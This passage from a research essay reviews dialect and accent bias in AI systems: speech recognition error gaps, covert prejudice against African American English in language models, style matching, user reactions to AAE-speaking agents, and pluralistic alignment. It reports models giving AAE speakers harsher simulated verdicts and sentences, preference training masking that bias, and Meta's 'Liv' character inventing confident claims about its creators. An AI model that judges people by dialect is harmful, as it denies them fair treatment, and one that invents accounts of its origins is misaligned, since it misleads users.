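The unequal treatment starts before a model is tuned to sound human. Yang measured how well nine base models could predict the text of the problems. AAE was harder for all nine to predict, by an average of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, which means that they gave each token of AAE a probability about 43% lower ($1 - e^{-0.56}$). This makes the scarcity of AAE in the training text a plausible cause, although text that is harder to predict isn't necessarily harder to understand. Post-training could add to the problem, since Mire and colleagues found that reward models score worse on artificial AAE. There is no good evidence that making a model sound human adds to it.

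### Misheard speech

People who talk to a voice assistant may get worse service before a language model has read a word. Developers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

If the system transcribes a customer's "The zipper be sticking" as "The zipper is sticking", it has replaced one word out of four, so the error rate is 25%. The transcript looks fine, but it omits that the zipper sticks repeatedly, and the chatbot that reads it can't detect the omission.

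The best-known measurement of this problem is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) by Allison Koenecke and her colleagues. They ran interviews with Black and white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger systems had fixed this, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings. For each set, the paper compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap in error rate, averaged over the systems, ranged from 9 percentage points (Southern British against Irish English) to 26 points (mainstream American against Vietnamese-accented English, for sentences from *The Little Prince*).

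The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. Some systems also did far worse on an accent than earlier systems had, by as much as 65 points.

These figures are for the accents the systems handle worst, so the typical gap is smaller. With 16 systems, only a fairly strong downward trend would be statistically significant, so the gap may be closing slowly in some of the other sets. Metzger and colleagues focused on people who speak English as a second language, so their results don't show how much has changed for the Black Americans Koenecke studied.

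They attribute this to what developers measure. Of the 61 evaluations they counted in the technical reports for these systems, only 12 covered accent variety at all. Developers always tested mainstream American English, often in several situations. A new system that did worse with American speakers would therefore fail a test before release, but one that did worse with Vietnamese speakers might pass them all.

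None of this comes from trying to make a chatbot seem more human. But a developer who adds a voice for that purpose also invites people to speak to the chatbot, and some of them will get worse service than they did when they typed.

Some newer models process audio directly instead of reading a transcript, and the evidence on these is more encouraging. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model answered about 80% of English multiple-choice questions correctly in American and British accents and 79% in Indian accents. Reversing the arbitrary order of the answer choices had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

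Multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model gives everyone equally useful advice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of replies to speakers with six accents. In 238 comparisons judged by a language model, no accent got significantly better or worse replies than mainstream American English. But the gap between accents varied by model. LFM2-Audio's replies to a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its replies to an Eastern European one, while the largest difference for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. A shop that wants to serve its callers equally would have to test the model it plans to use.

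### Judging people by their dialect

People have long used speech to decide whom to turn away, a practice the linguist John Baugh called linguistic profiling. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed two researchers who described experiments from the late 1990s onward in which callers with different dialects phoned American landlords about apartments. Landlords offered fewer viewings and less information to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about their income.

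In the 1960s, psychologists and linguists developed the matched-guise experiment to study such reactions. Listeners hear the same speaker say the same thing in two accents, usually without knowing that it is one person, and rate each "speaker" for qualities such as intelligence. Since the message and the voice are the same, the accent should account for any difference in the ratings.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method for language models:

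1. They took a text in AAE, such as a tweet, and a Standard English version with the same meaning.
2. They put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [text] tends to be".
3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.
4. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities after the two versions and averaged the result over many pairs of texts.

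The score for an adjective $x$ over $n$ pairs is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{AAE text}_i)}{P(x \mid \text{SAE text}_i)}$$

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after an AAE text and 0.2% after its Standard English version, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is about 0.41. If the average of these logarithms is positive, the model associates the adjective with AAE. The prompt never mentions race, so it contains no obvious cue to trigger what a model has learned about avoiding racist statements.

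The models associated AAE with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had ever recorded in experiments with people. When the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, their associations were much more positive.

When Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions, the models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of Standard English speakers. When sentencing a murderer to either life imprisonment or death, they chose death for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of Standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, and a model with real evidence might give the dialect less weight. But a model that sorts hundreds of short messages for an employer or a landlord also has little evidence except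 how people write.

This prejudice also appeared in older models such as GPT-2, which nobody had tuned for conversation, so human-likeness tuning can't be its origin. Preference training seems to hide it. Hofmann and colleagues found that such training improved what models said openly about Black people but left the associations with their dialect in place. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by applying DPO and two other methods to Llama 3 8B, and concluded that current techniques don't adequately remove covert bias. A warm manner could make the problem harder to notice, since few people would suspect a courteous model of being biased against them, but neither team tested manner separately.

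### Race, prestige and register

Most AAE speakers are Black, and AAE has less prestige than Standard English. Either difference could affect how a model judges its speakers. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada, whom Smith interviewed, designed an experiment to separate race from prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nearly all speakers of both are Black, but the standard variety is the one used in schools and offices. If a model rates a Pidgin speaker lower than a speaker of Nigerian Standard English, race alone can't be the reason.

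According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They measured the probabilities that ten open models gave to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady" when assessing the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate. They found that the models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

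The experiment produced more than half a million scores, but they came from only 260 independent examples of dialect. With 260 groups, four varieties, three situations and ten models, there were 31,200 combinations, each with about 16 scores.

Orji overlooks register in arguing that, because the four versions mean the same thing, any difference in the model's response must come from the dialect. AAE and Pidgin are more common in casual talk than in formal writing, so a model might judge someone harshly for being too casual in a rental application, whatever the dialect. The earlier experiment is open to the same doubt if the Standard English versions of its tweets were more formal. Kou and colleagues controlled for this in their study of chatbots' replies by including a casual Standard English version of each request, and a matched-guise experiment could do the same.

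Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests miss this bias because it is in the probabilities of words, not in the text a model writes. A chatbot that slightly raises the probability of "shady" but never writes the word doesn't hurt the customer. But a company can use the probabilities directly, for example to rank tenants by the probability the model assigns to "reliable". A small difference can then determine who gets a viewing.

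Models are also biased against white speakers of regional dialects, so race can't be the whole explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested associated speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives and made decisions that reflected those associations. The bias was stronger when the prompt explicitly called someone a dialect speaker than when it only showed how the person wrote. This is the reverse of the American pattern, perhaps because developers have trained models to be careful about race but have paid little attention to regional dialect speakers.

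A speaker's accent can also affect a model's decisions. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much audio models' answers changed with the speaker's accent in five tasks. In a check with 24 speakers, the average score for this change was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a job candidate. A different answer isn't necessarily a worse one, but a company that tested its model only on hiring could miss a larger effect in everyday conversations.

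### Demeaning imitations

When a stereotype in a model's probabilities shows up in its writing, the result is a demeaning portrayal. Open rudeness seems to be uncommon, though. *The Voice Behind the Words* compared replies to different accents for respectfulness, and 88% of the comparisons were ties because the models were equally polite to everyone. The replies differed in how helpful their advice was.

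Imitating a user's dialect is a bigger risk, as the stereotyping replies that Fleisig and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 showed. Training a model to sound more like its user also has its clearest causal effect here, because Kou and colleagues' small model exaggerated its Singlish after training on pairs that rewarded only dialect. But the exaggeration came from rewarding dialect without an upper limit, and the calibrated pairs largely avoided it.

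An imitation can also contain the right amount of dialect and still be wrong, for example if it uses habitual "be" for something that can't recur. To detect such mistakes, a developer needs to know the contexts in which people use each feature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) uses interviews and tweets by AAE speakers to establish where features such as "ain't" typically occur, then compares three models' usage with the speakers' usage.

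Social class raises a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that models could amplify hierarchies between ways of speaking, and they doubt that researchers can use models as stand-ins for people when language style matters. A company that tests its chatbot on simulated working-class customers may be using caricatures of how those customers speak.

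### When a model picks up the user's style

A study of workplace writing suggests that adapting to users can put them at a disadvantage, although the cases so far suggest that models should adapt better. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version was more direct. The other had more of the features that linguists have associated with women, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". For example, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together".

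They gave both versions to four older models: GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. The models generally wrote plainer, less formal documents in response to the version associated with women. The table gives averages for GPT-4. The formality score is higher for text with many nouns and few verbs and pronouns, and the grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs.

| Document and measure | Request with features associated with women | Request with features associated with men |
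|---|---|---|
| Email, formality | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Job application, formality | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Email, grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job application, grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, quotes Van Koevering as saying, "Some responses were so bad I couldn't believe the model would suggest it." Some may have been, but a difference of less than half a school year is hard to notice in a typical email. Of the four models, only GPT-4 wrote significantly shorter documents, and only for emails, although the study's summary lists shorter responses as a finding. That difference was no longer significant when Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment with names added.

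Plainer writing isn't always worse, since a team may prefer an email that is easier to read. For a job application, the effect depends on how an employer reacts, and the study didn't ask any employers. In a small supplementary test, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents and judged the writers equally competent in 67. It favoured the writer of the document produced from the more direct request in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11. This hints at a disadvantage for people who make less direct requests, but GPT-4 has stylistic biases of its own.

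The rewritten requests also exaggerate how people write. For emails, the version associated with women contained nine hedges on average, and the other about three. Annotators rated the hedged versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the direct ones. A woman who types one "maybe" would probably see a smaller effect. The model seems to respond to phrasing rather than the writer's gender, because signing the document with a woman's or a man's name made no significant difference.

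Van Koevering and Field argue that the models weren't simply mirroring the requests, because a request's formality explained at most about 8% of the variation in the reply's formality. But a weak correlation between individual requests and replies doesn't rule out partial matching. The two versions of the requests differed by about 15 points in formality, and the emails GPT-4 wrote differed by about 3, as one would expect if the model reproduced a fifth of the difference between its users. Some features of the requests also appeared in the documents. Job applications averaged 1.06 hedges after a hedged request and 0.85 after a direct one.

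The requests associated with women had at least seven times as many polite expressions, but that politeness didn't carry over into the models' writing. The models apparently matched their politeness to the document, and they could presumably learn to do the same with formality.

The study varied only the users' language, so, as with the other complaints, it can't show whether tuning for human-likeness contributes. But a developer who rewards a model for picking up its user's style would be rewarding this behavior, and might see the plainer job application as a success.

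### Treating everyone alike or matching everyone

One response is to require a model to treat every user alike. This works well for the job application, because two people with the same qualifications who ask for the same letter should get equally good letters, however they phrase the request.

The rule fails when the same treatment has different effects. A shop that runs all its calls through one speech recognition system treats every caller alike, but the system makes more mistakes with some of them. The rule also leaves open whose style everyone should get, and in practice it will usually be the standard one. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study in which models rewrote text in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.3% of the expressions that marked the writer's culture, including conventions of politeness.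 The best model removed 3.5% and the worst 20.5%. Most of the markers survived, but a banker in Lagos writing to a colleague she has known for ten years may have had good reasons to use the ones the models removed.

Ignoring style can also mean ignoring information. For example, a customer who writes "maybe we should cancel the order" may not have decided yet. If the shop's chatbot treats her message exactly like "cancel the order", she could lose boots she still wants.

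The opposite rule is to match every user. It respects the banker's style and would give the customer with the sticking zipper a reply in her own dialect if she wants one. But it assumes the person who writes the request will also read the result. Someone who asks, "Maybe you could help me with a cover letter?" is hedging to be polite to the chatbot, and hedging about her qualifications won't help her with an employer. Matching a user's dialect can do even more harm. If a landlord screens applications with a model like those Abdullah and Orji tested, writing in AAE could count against an applicant before anyone has looked at her income.

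Van Koevering and Field propose that models should write for the audience of a document instead of responding to the register of the request. A chatbot could then discuss the cover letter with her as casually as she likes but write the letter for an employer. This avoids the main mistake of each rule, but the model must identify the audience and what the writer wants from them. The banker is writing to a friend, but a model given only the words "make this more professional" may write for a stranger.

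Writing for the audience also means accepting the audience's prejudices. A rental application in Standard English may get the customer a viewing, but she has to change how she writes, while the landlord will go on judging applicants by their grammar.

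## Alienation: how speakers react to being answered in the standard or in their own variety

Alienation here means finding that a system meant for everyone was not made with you in mind. Suppose the shop's chatbot understands that the customer's zipper sticks repeatedly and approves her refund in friendly Standard English. She has received good service and wasn't penalized for her grammar, but she may still conclude that the company never considered people who talk like her.

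Alienation differs from poor service, which can happen to people the designers had in mind. It also differs from dislike, since a man who is tired of exclamation marks can dislike a chatbot's tone without inferring that its makers forgot about people like him. Alienation doesn't have to hurt. One participant in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) said that "places weren't created for everyone" and added that they didn't take such things deeply.

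### People whom voice assistants mishear

Most of the evidence on alienation concerns speech recognition. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 Black Americans keep a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so that it would understand them, and 23 reported frustration when it made errors. One described its intended user as "the standard middle-aged white American, which I am not". Fifteen agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, while 9 disagreed. The researchers recruited only people who already blamed errors on the way they spoke, so the diaries can't show how common that belief is.

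Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 people from four American communities, including Black speakers in Atlanta and Native Americans in Tucson. From a list of problems with voice technology, 53.5% selected cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. A participant on the Gulf Coast used a "white voice" with Siri, Apple's assistant, to get an immediate result. A Navajo speaker felt that the technology was not made for them, yet asked "what am I doing wrong" each time it failed. Another participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

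About half of the respondents said they sometimes stopped using the technology when it failed, but three quarters said they would record their voices to help improve it. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more excluded these speakers feel than mainstream speakers whom assistants also mishear.

In an experiment by Wenzel and colleagues (2023), *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, 54 Black and 54 white Americans each gave 14 requests to a voice assistant over a video call. The assistant was a researcher playing computer-generated replies. It got one request wrong for half of each group and five wrong for the other half, and the higher rate was about what Koenecke's team had measured for Black speakers. In one error, a participant asked for Lionel Richie's "Hello" and got Adele's. The errors were scripted, so they did not depend on how anyone spoke.

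Black participants who encountered five mistakes were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem, thought less well of the groups they belonged to and were in a worse mood than those who encountered one. They also rated the assistant lower, at 4.46 on average compared with 5.30. White participants' ratings didn't differ significantly. The extra mistakes harmed only their self-esteem, and lowered it less than they did among Black participants.

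Unequal service can't explain this result, because the assistant made the same mistakes with both groups. Wenzel and colleagues interpret the mistakes as microaggressions, everyday slights that remind people of prejudice against their group. A white user can blame a mistake on a bad connection, while a Black user may have heard "I didn't understand what you said" from people too. This interpretation is plausible, but the published measures cover mood and self-esteem, not whether participants thought the assistant was made for people like them. The study also had only about 27 people for each combination of race and error rate, and each person used the assistant once.

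In all these studies, the technology either failed to understand speakers or simulated a failure to understand them. A chatbot that understands a message in African American English (AAE) and answers in Standard English may not alienate anyone, and answering in AAE may not help.

### Choosing between two agents

Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the words and phrases common among LGBTQ people in the United States. Much Queer slang comes from AAE through Black drag performers. The researchers expected people to trust, rely on and prefer an agent that used their own variety.

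Each participant watched two short videos made to test attention. In one, people pass basketballs while someone in a gorilla suit walks through. Participants then answered questions that most people find very hard, such as what color watch a woman was wearing. An AI agent offered help with each question, using Standard English for one video and the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could click "Use LLM's response" or "I'll figure it out myself". Reliance was the share of times they accepted the help.

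Each of the agents' scripted replies combined a friendly phrase, such as "I'd be happy to help", with a moderately confident one, such as "I would say it's". The replies left out the answer, so participants could judge an agent only by how it spoke. GPT-4 translated the phrases into AAE, using interviews and tweets as examples, and wrote the Queer slang by imitating celebrities such as RuPaul. The team kept a phrase only if at least four of five people recruited online recognized the variety.

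Afterwards, participants rated each agent for trust, satisfaction, frustration and social presence (a sense of connection with it), and said which they preferred. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. Positive numbers favor the Standard English agent.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
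|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Preference | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Speakers of African American English favored the Standard English agent on every measure except social presence. Queer slang speakers felt more connected to the agent that used slang but also found it more frustrating, and as a group they preferred neither agent.

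Most of these effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen reliance score for the Standard English agent would be higher than one for the AAE agent about 53% of the time. The two groups differ clearly in trust and preference but hardly in reliance (0.12 and 0.08), although only the first reliance figure is statistically significant.

Participants also explained their choice in their own words. AAE speakers most often praised the Standard English agent for being easy to understand (15.6% of participants) or for its formality (11.6%). About 9% said the AAE agent resonated with them, and one wrote that "her answers felt more like me talking". Others said the AAE agent "sounds like a joke" or didn't "know how to speak proper English". One disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

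Comments on the Queer slang agent were warmer. Nearly a third of participants expressed positive emotions, including one who enjoyed "being called diva", though 7% found the slang exaggerated and 5% found it disrespectful. Basoah and colleagues point out that people often learn AAE at home as their first language, whereas most people who use Queer slang pick it up later. This could make the slang easier to enjoy as a performance, but the experiment didn't test this.

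Basoah and colleagues attribute the AAE speakers' preference mainly to the agent's failure to use AAE naturally and respectfully. The comments give this explanation little support, since only 3.4% of participants called the AAE agent unnatural and 1.4% called it disrespectful, far fewer than praised the other agent's clarity. The statistical tests also excluded the roughly one-fifth of AAE speakers who had not recognized the difference between the agents' varieties as intended, so the preference appears among people who accepted the agent's language as AAE.

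The task may have favored Standard English. Participants had to recall facts, and slang adds nothing useful to a guess about, for example, a watch. The questions were also in Standard English, and participants answered by clicking buttons, so the agent had none of their own writing to match. In terms of accommodation theory, it converged on an assumption about how these people talk. A stranger who opened a conversation that way might get the same reaction.

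### A Black voice with standard wording

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) covered more situations with far fewer people. They took 100 ready-made conversations in which a chatbot played a role such as shop assistant, doctor, teacher or friend. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines with a low, medium or high amount of AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and still used it often rated the conversations.

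The Standard English version got the best average score on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and in suiting the chatbot's role. Ratings fell as the amount of AAE rose. The heaviest versions contained more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation, and Finch and colleagues think these made the versions exaggerated and offensive. Some raters also noticed that the models had been told to write as a middle-aged Black woman but mostly sounded like a young man.

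The results changed when Finch and colleagues gave the chatbot a synthetic voice based on a recording of a Black woman. Eight students compared it with a mainstream American voice. They rated the Black voice with standard wording best overall, and found it more like themselves, easier to communicate with and better suited to its role than the mainstream voice. They still rated the Black voice warmer than the mainstream one when its wording included a little AAE, but again rated it poorly when the wording included a lot.

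Only eight students rated the chatbot, and the improvements were modest. The students also judged conversations between the chatbot and someone else with a mainstream American voice, so here too the chatbot wasn't adapting to an AAE speaker. But these raters welcomed a machine that sounded Black, so they probably rejected AAE grammar for some other reason.

Other research suggests that people can like a chatbot with a Black identity. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of therapy chatbots in which users felt closer to a chatbot that shared their race. This preference was strongest among Black participants.

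### The reaction to "Liv"

Giving an AI character a Black identity can also cause outrage. In January 2025, Instagram users found "Liv", an AI character that Meta, Instagram's owner, had launched in 2023 with a profile describing a "proud Black queer momma of two". According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), critics raised concerns about "digital blackface as a service", a reference to shows in which white performers darkened their faces to caricature Black people. Users also reported that they couldn't block Meta's AI characters. Meta removed Liv and 27 others.

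When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked the chatbot Liv who had created it, Liv replied that its creators had admitted to lacking diverse references, Common Dreams' *'Genuinely Weird' and 'WTF'* reports. According to Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts*, it also told her that its programming treated white as the "default or neutral identity" and that it changed its backstory to suit the user's apparent ethnicity. These replies are poor evidence of who built Liv or how, though many people took them as confessions. A language model can produce a plausible story about its origins without any knowledge of them.

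Liv's dialect was at most a small part of the offense. The character claimed a race, a sexuality and two children, none of which a chatbot can have. A chatbot that says it is a machine makes no such claims when it replies in AAE. Its reply can still be appropriation, the taking of a group's forms of expression by outsiders, often for profit and without benefiting the group's members. In Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don’t You Understand More People Like Me?*, the communication scholar Miriam Sweeney makes this complaint about assistants with the voices of Black celebrities such as Samuel L. Jackson. She argues that companies use these voices to entertain white customers while ignoring Black ones, whom the same assistants often misunderstand.

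A developer therefore faces the dilemma that Smith and colleagues described. Replying in Standard English can exclude AAE speakers, but replying in AAE can mock them or appropriate their speech.

The evidence that imitating dialect alienates people is more direct, however, than the evidence that answering in Standard English does. People have objected to imitations of dialect in experiments and in public. The evidence that Standard English excludes people comes mostly from assistants that misheard them, or from older chatbots whose replies also seemed condescending. Nobody has shown that AAE speakers commonly feel excluded by a chatbot that understands them and answers politely in Standard English.

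### Why AAE speakers chose Standard English

Basoah and colleagues favor poor imitation as the explanation, and the low ratings for heavy AAE in the study by Finch and colleagues fit it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence against it in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They had three language models continue interviews with Black Americans and tweets in AAE, then asked 228 Black Americans to rate the models' continuations and the original speakers' words without knowing which was which.

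For the interviews, raters found the models' AAE at least as authentic as the real speakers'. On a scale from −2 to 2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, they gave GPT-4o mini's continuations 1.01 and the real ones 0.39. On average, they disagreed that the models' continuations were mocking, but they leaned slightly toward calling Llama 3's tweets mocking. A model may also have scored higher than the real speakers because it exaggerated the dialect.

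The raters also judged how offended they would be if a chatbot said texts taken from real interviews. Their average score was −0.78 for interviews in AAE and −1.48 for radio interviews in Standard English. Both scores mean they mostly wouldn't have minded, but they were less comfortable with a chatbot using the words of actual Black speakers. The interviews differed in subject as well as dialect, which could explain some of the gap. If dialect explains the rest, raters would still somewhat prefer Standard English from a chatbot that imitated AAE perfectly.

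A second possibility is that people think Standard English suits a machine, or the job it is doing. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 other Black Americans which variety they would want in seven situations. In most of them, the favorite answers were Standard English or being able to choose between the two varieties. Standard English was especially popular for email, while more people were happy for text-message autocomplete to detect and match their variety.

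Speakers of other varieties make a similar distinction. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists from several countries marked which features of their own English an AI model should use in its replies. They rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. All of them rejected the filler "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", although they agreed that people say it all the time. Native speakers of six national varieties, including Irish and Nigerian English, chose replies with few dialect features over replies with many in 81% of comparisons, and the reverse in 4%.

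The filler "like" is common in American speech too, so a preference for American English can't be the only reason for rejecting it. People seem to expect a machine's written replies to be tidier than speech. But the milder replies still had local spelling and vocabulary, and the comparison didn't include AAE. Still, in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used, although Brazilians and Japanese later reacted differently to humanlike designs.

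Whether a chatbot should use a dialect may also depend on who is entitled to speak it. Basoah and colleagues suggest that speaking AAE is tied to belonging to a community, and a chatbot can't belong to one. On this view, imitating AAE more accurately makes the intrusion worse.

The third explanation is internalized stigma, in which speakers have absorbed other people's low opinion of their dialect. The comment about "proper English" and the person who felt inadequate in their first language both suggest this. Only 1.6% of AAE speakers in the experiment called the AAE agent's language improper, but that is weak evidence against this explanation, because someone who has absorbed a prejudice may experience it as a preference for clarity.

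Stigma and suitability are also hard to separate. A woman who thinks AAE is wrong for a bank's chatbot may be matching language to the setting, as she does when she leaves the filler "like" out of a letter, or she may have learned from teachers and employers that AAE is wrong wherever money is involved.

An experiment could separate the explanations better by varying one thing at a time. AAE speakers would chat in their own words and receive replies in Standard English or AAE. A model would write the AAE replies for some participants, and skilled AAE speakers would write them for others. Participants would believe they were talking to either a machine or a Black employee, and would either ask about a loan or plan a cookout. Weeks earlier, everyone would have rated recordings of people speaking AAE for intelligence and correctness, in a survey that seemed unrelated. The table shows what each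 explanation predicts.

| If the preference for Standard English comes from | It should shrink most when |
|---|---|
| Poor imitation | AAE speakers write the replies |
| A sense of what suits a machine | participants believe a Black employee is replying |
| A sense of what suits the task | the conversation is casual |
| Internalized stigma | participants had rated AAE highly in the earlier survey |

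The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change shrinks an effect by $\delta$ (in units of *d*), each group needs roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, if *d* is based on each person's difference between the two agents. Detecting that better AAE halves the preference of 0.44 would take about 320 people per group. For the trust effect of 0.19, it would take about 1,700. This is one reason to ask people which agent they prefer, even though what they do may matter more.

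### Taking the preference at its word

If stigma explains part of the preference, critics can call it adaptive, meaning that people formed it by adjusting to what they could get. Machines have nearly always answered AAE speakers in Standard English, and many of these speakers had teachers who called their grammar wrong. Finch and colleagues suspect that the long dominance of Standard English in technology shaped their raters' expectations, and that more exposure to other varieties might change them.

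That history alone doesn't discredit the preference. A white office worker who finds Standard English natural in a chatbot also likes what he grew up with, and nobody thinks his preference needs correcting. The charge also requires that AAE speakers hold the preference because people treated their speech unjustly, and that they would give it up if they had a good alternative. No experiment has tested either claim. The survey by Sandoval and colleagues is some evidence against the charge, because respondents wanted more flexibility in text messages than in email, and people who had merely resigned themselves to Standard English would probably have chosen it everywhere. But people who had learned where AAE gets them into trouble might answer the same way.

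Developers also have a duty to respect what people say they want. A developer who answered AAE speakers in AAE against their stated wishes, believing that prejudice had distorted their judgment, would be claiming to know their minds better than they do. Teachers and employers have long made similar claims about how these speakers ought to talk. Speakers may also have a practical reason to prefer the standard, for example if the customer with the sticking zipper has to forward the refund confirmation to her bank.

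A company can respect this preference for Standard English without concluding that speakers would reject a chatbot that uses AAE well, because Basoah and colleagues only offered participants a choice between Standard English and GPT-4's scripted AAE. The preference also doesn't justify building a chatbot that can't understand AAE, since the people in the voice assistant studies wanted the technology to understand them, whatever voice it answered in.

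Researchers could test the charge of adaptive preference without overruling anyone. They could give willing AAE speakers both a Standard English chatbot and one whose AAE other speakers had judged to be good, and see which they end up using over several months. If most of them moved to AAE, the early preference would look like a product of limited choice. If they stayed with Standard English, developers would have much better reason to believe them. Even then, the majority's choice wouldn't settle what to do for the person who liked the AAE agent because it sounded like her own speech.

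## Designing for more than one way of talking

In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, AAE speakers as a group preferred the agent that used Standard English, but a minority identified with the one that used their dialect. A chatbot with only one way of talking will therefore disappoint some of them. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems for people whose values and norms differ, instead of training toward one averaged preference. Most of this research concerns opinions and values, but developers could apply the same ideas to how a model talks.

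### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, meaning those that have some evidence behind them or that many people would agree with. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
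- A steerably pluralistic model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a chosen perspective or attribute.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

Suppose the customer with the sticking zipper asks whether she can still return her boots, and the answer is yes. An Overton pluralistic chatbot would have to say yes several times, perhaps once briefly, once warmly and once in AAE. A single reply can mention several opinions, but it can't easily be both curt and chatty. This kind of pluralism makes more sense if she wants help writing a complaint, because she can choose between a blunt draft and a polite one.

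Steerable pluralism is a better fit for conversation because the chatbot would answer in whatever manner the user asked for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steerable pluralism. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can stereotype people. Unlike "Keep it short," an instruction such as "Answer as you would answer a Black customer" describes a group instead of the reply, so the model will fill in the rest from whatever it has learned about that group.

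The distributional kind is odd in a single conversation. Suppose customers' tastes split as in the earlier 80/20 example, and the chatbot picks a chatty manner for 80% of its replies and a reserved one for 20%, at random. The chance that five replies in a row have the same manner is

$$0.8^5 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.33$$

In two thirds of such conversations, the chatbot would change its manner at least once for no reason. The customer might get a cheerful greeting, then a curt question about her order number, and wonder what she had said wrong. The chatbot could instead pick one manner per conversation, but it would still suit her only by chance.

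Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, such as to test a survey. They add that randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control, and that it is unclear whose distribution a general product like ChatGPT should follow. A shop could still use the idea before launch by testing its chatbot on simulated customers whose writing varies as much as real customers' writing does, provided the simulations aren't caricatures.

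### What the preference datasets contain

Developers who want to serve different tastes need to know what those tastes are. One source is PRISM, a dataset that Cheng and colleagues used to study human-like tone. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 participants from around the world, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. In late 2023, the participants held about 8,000 conversations in English with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

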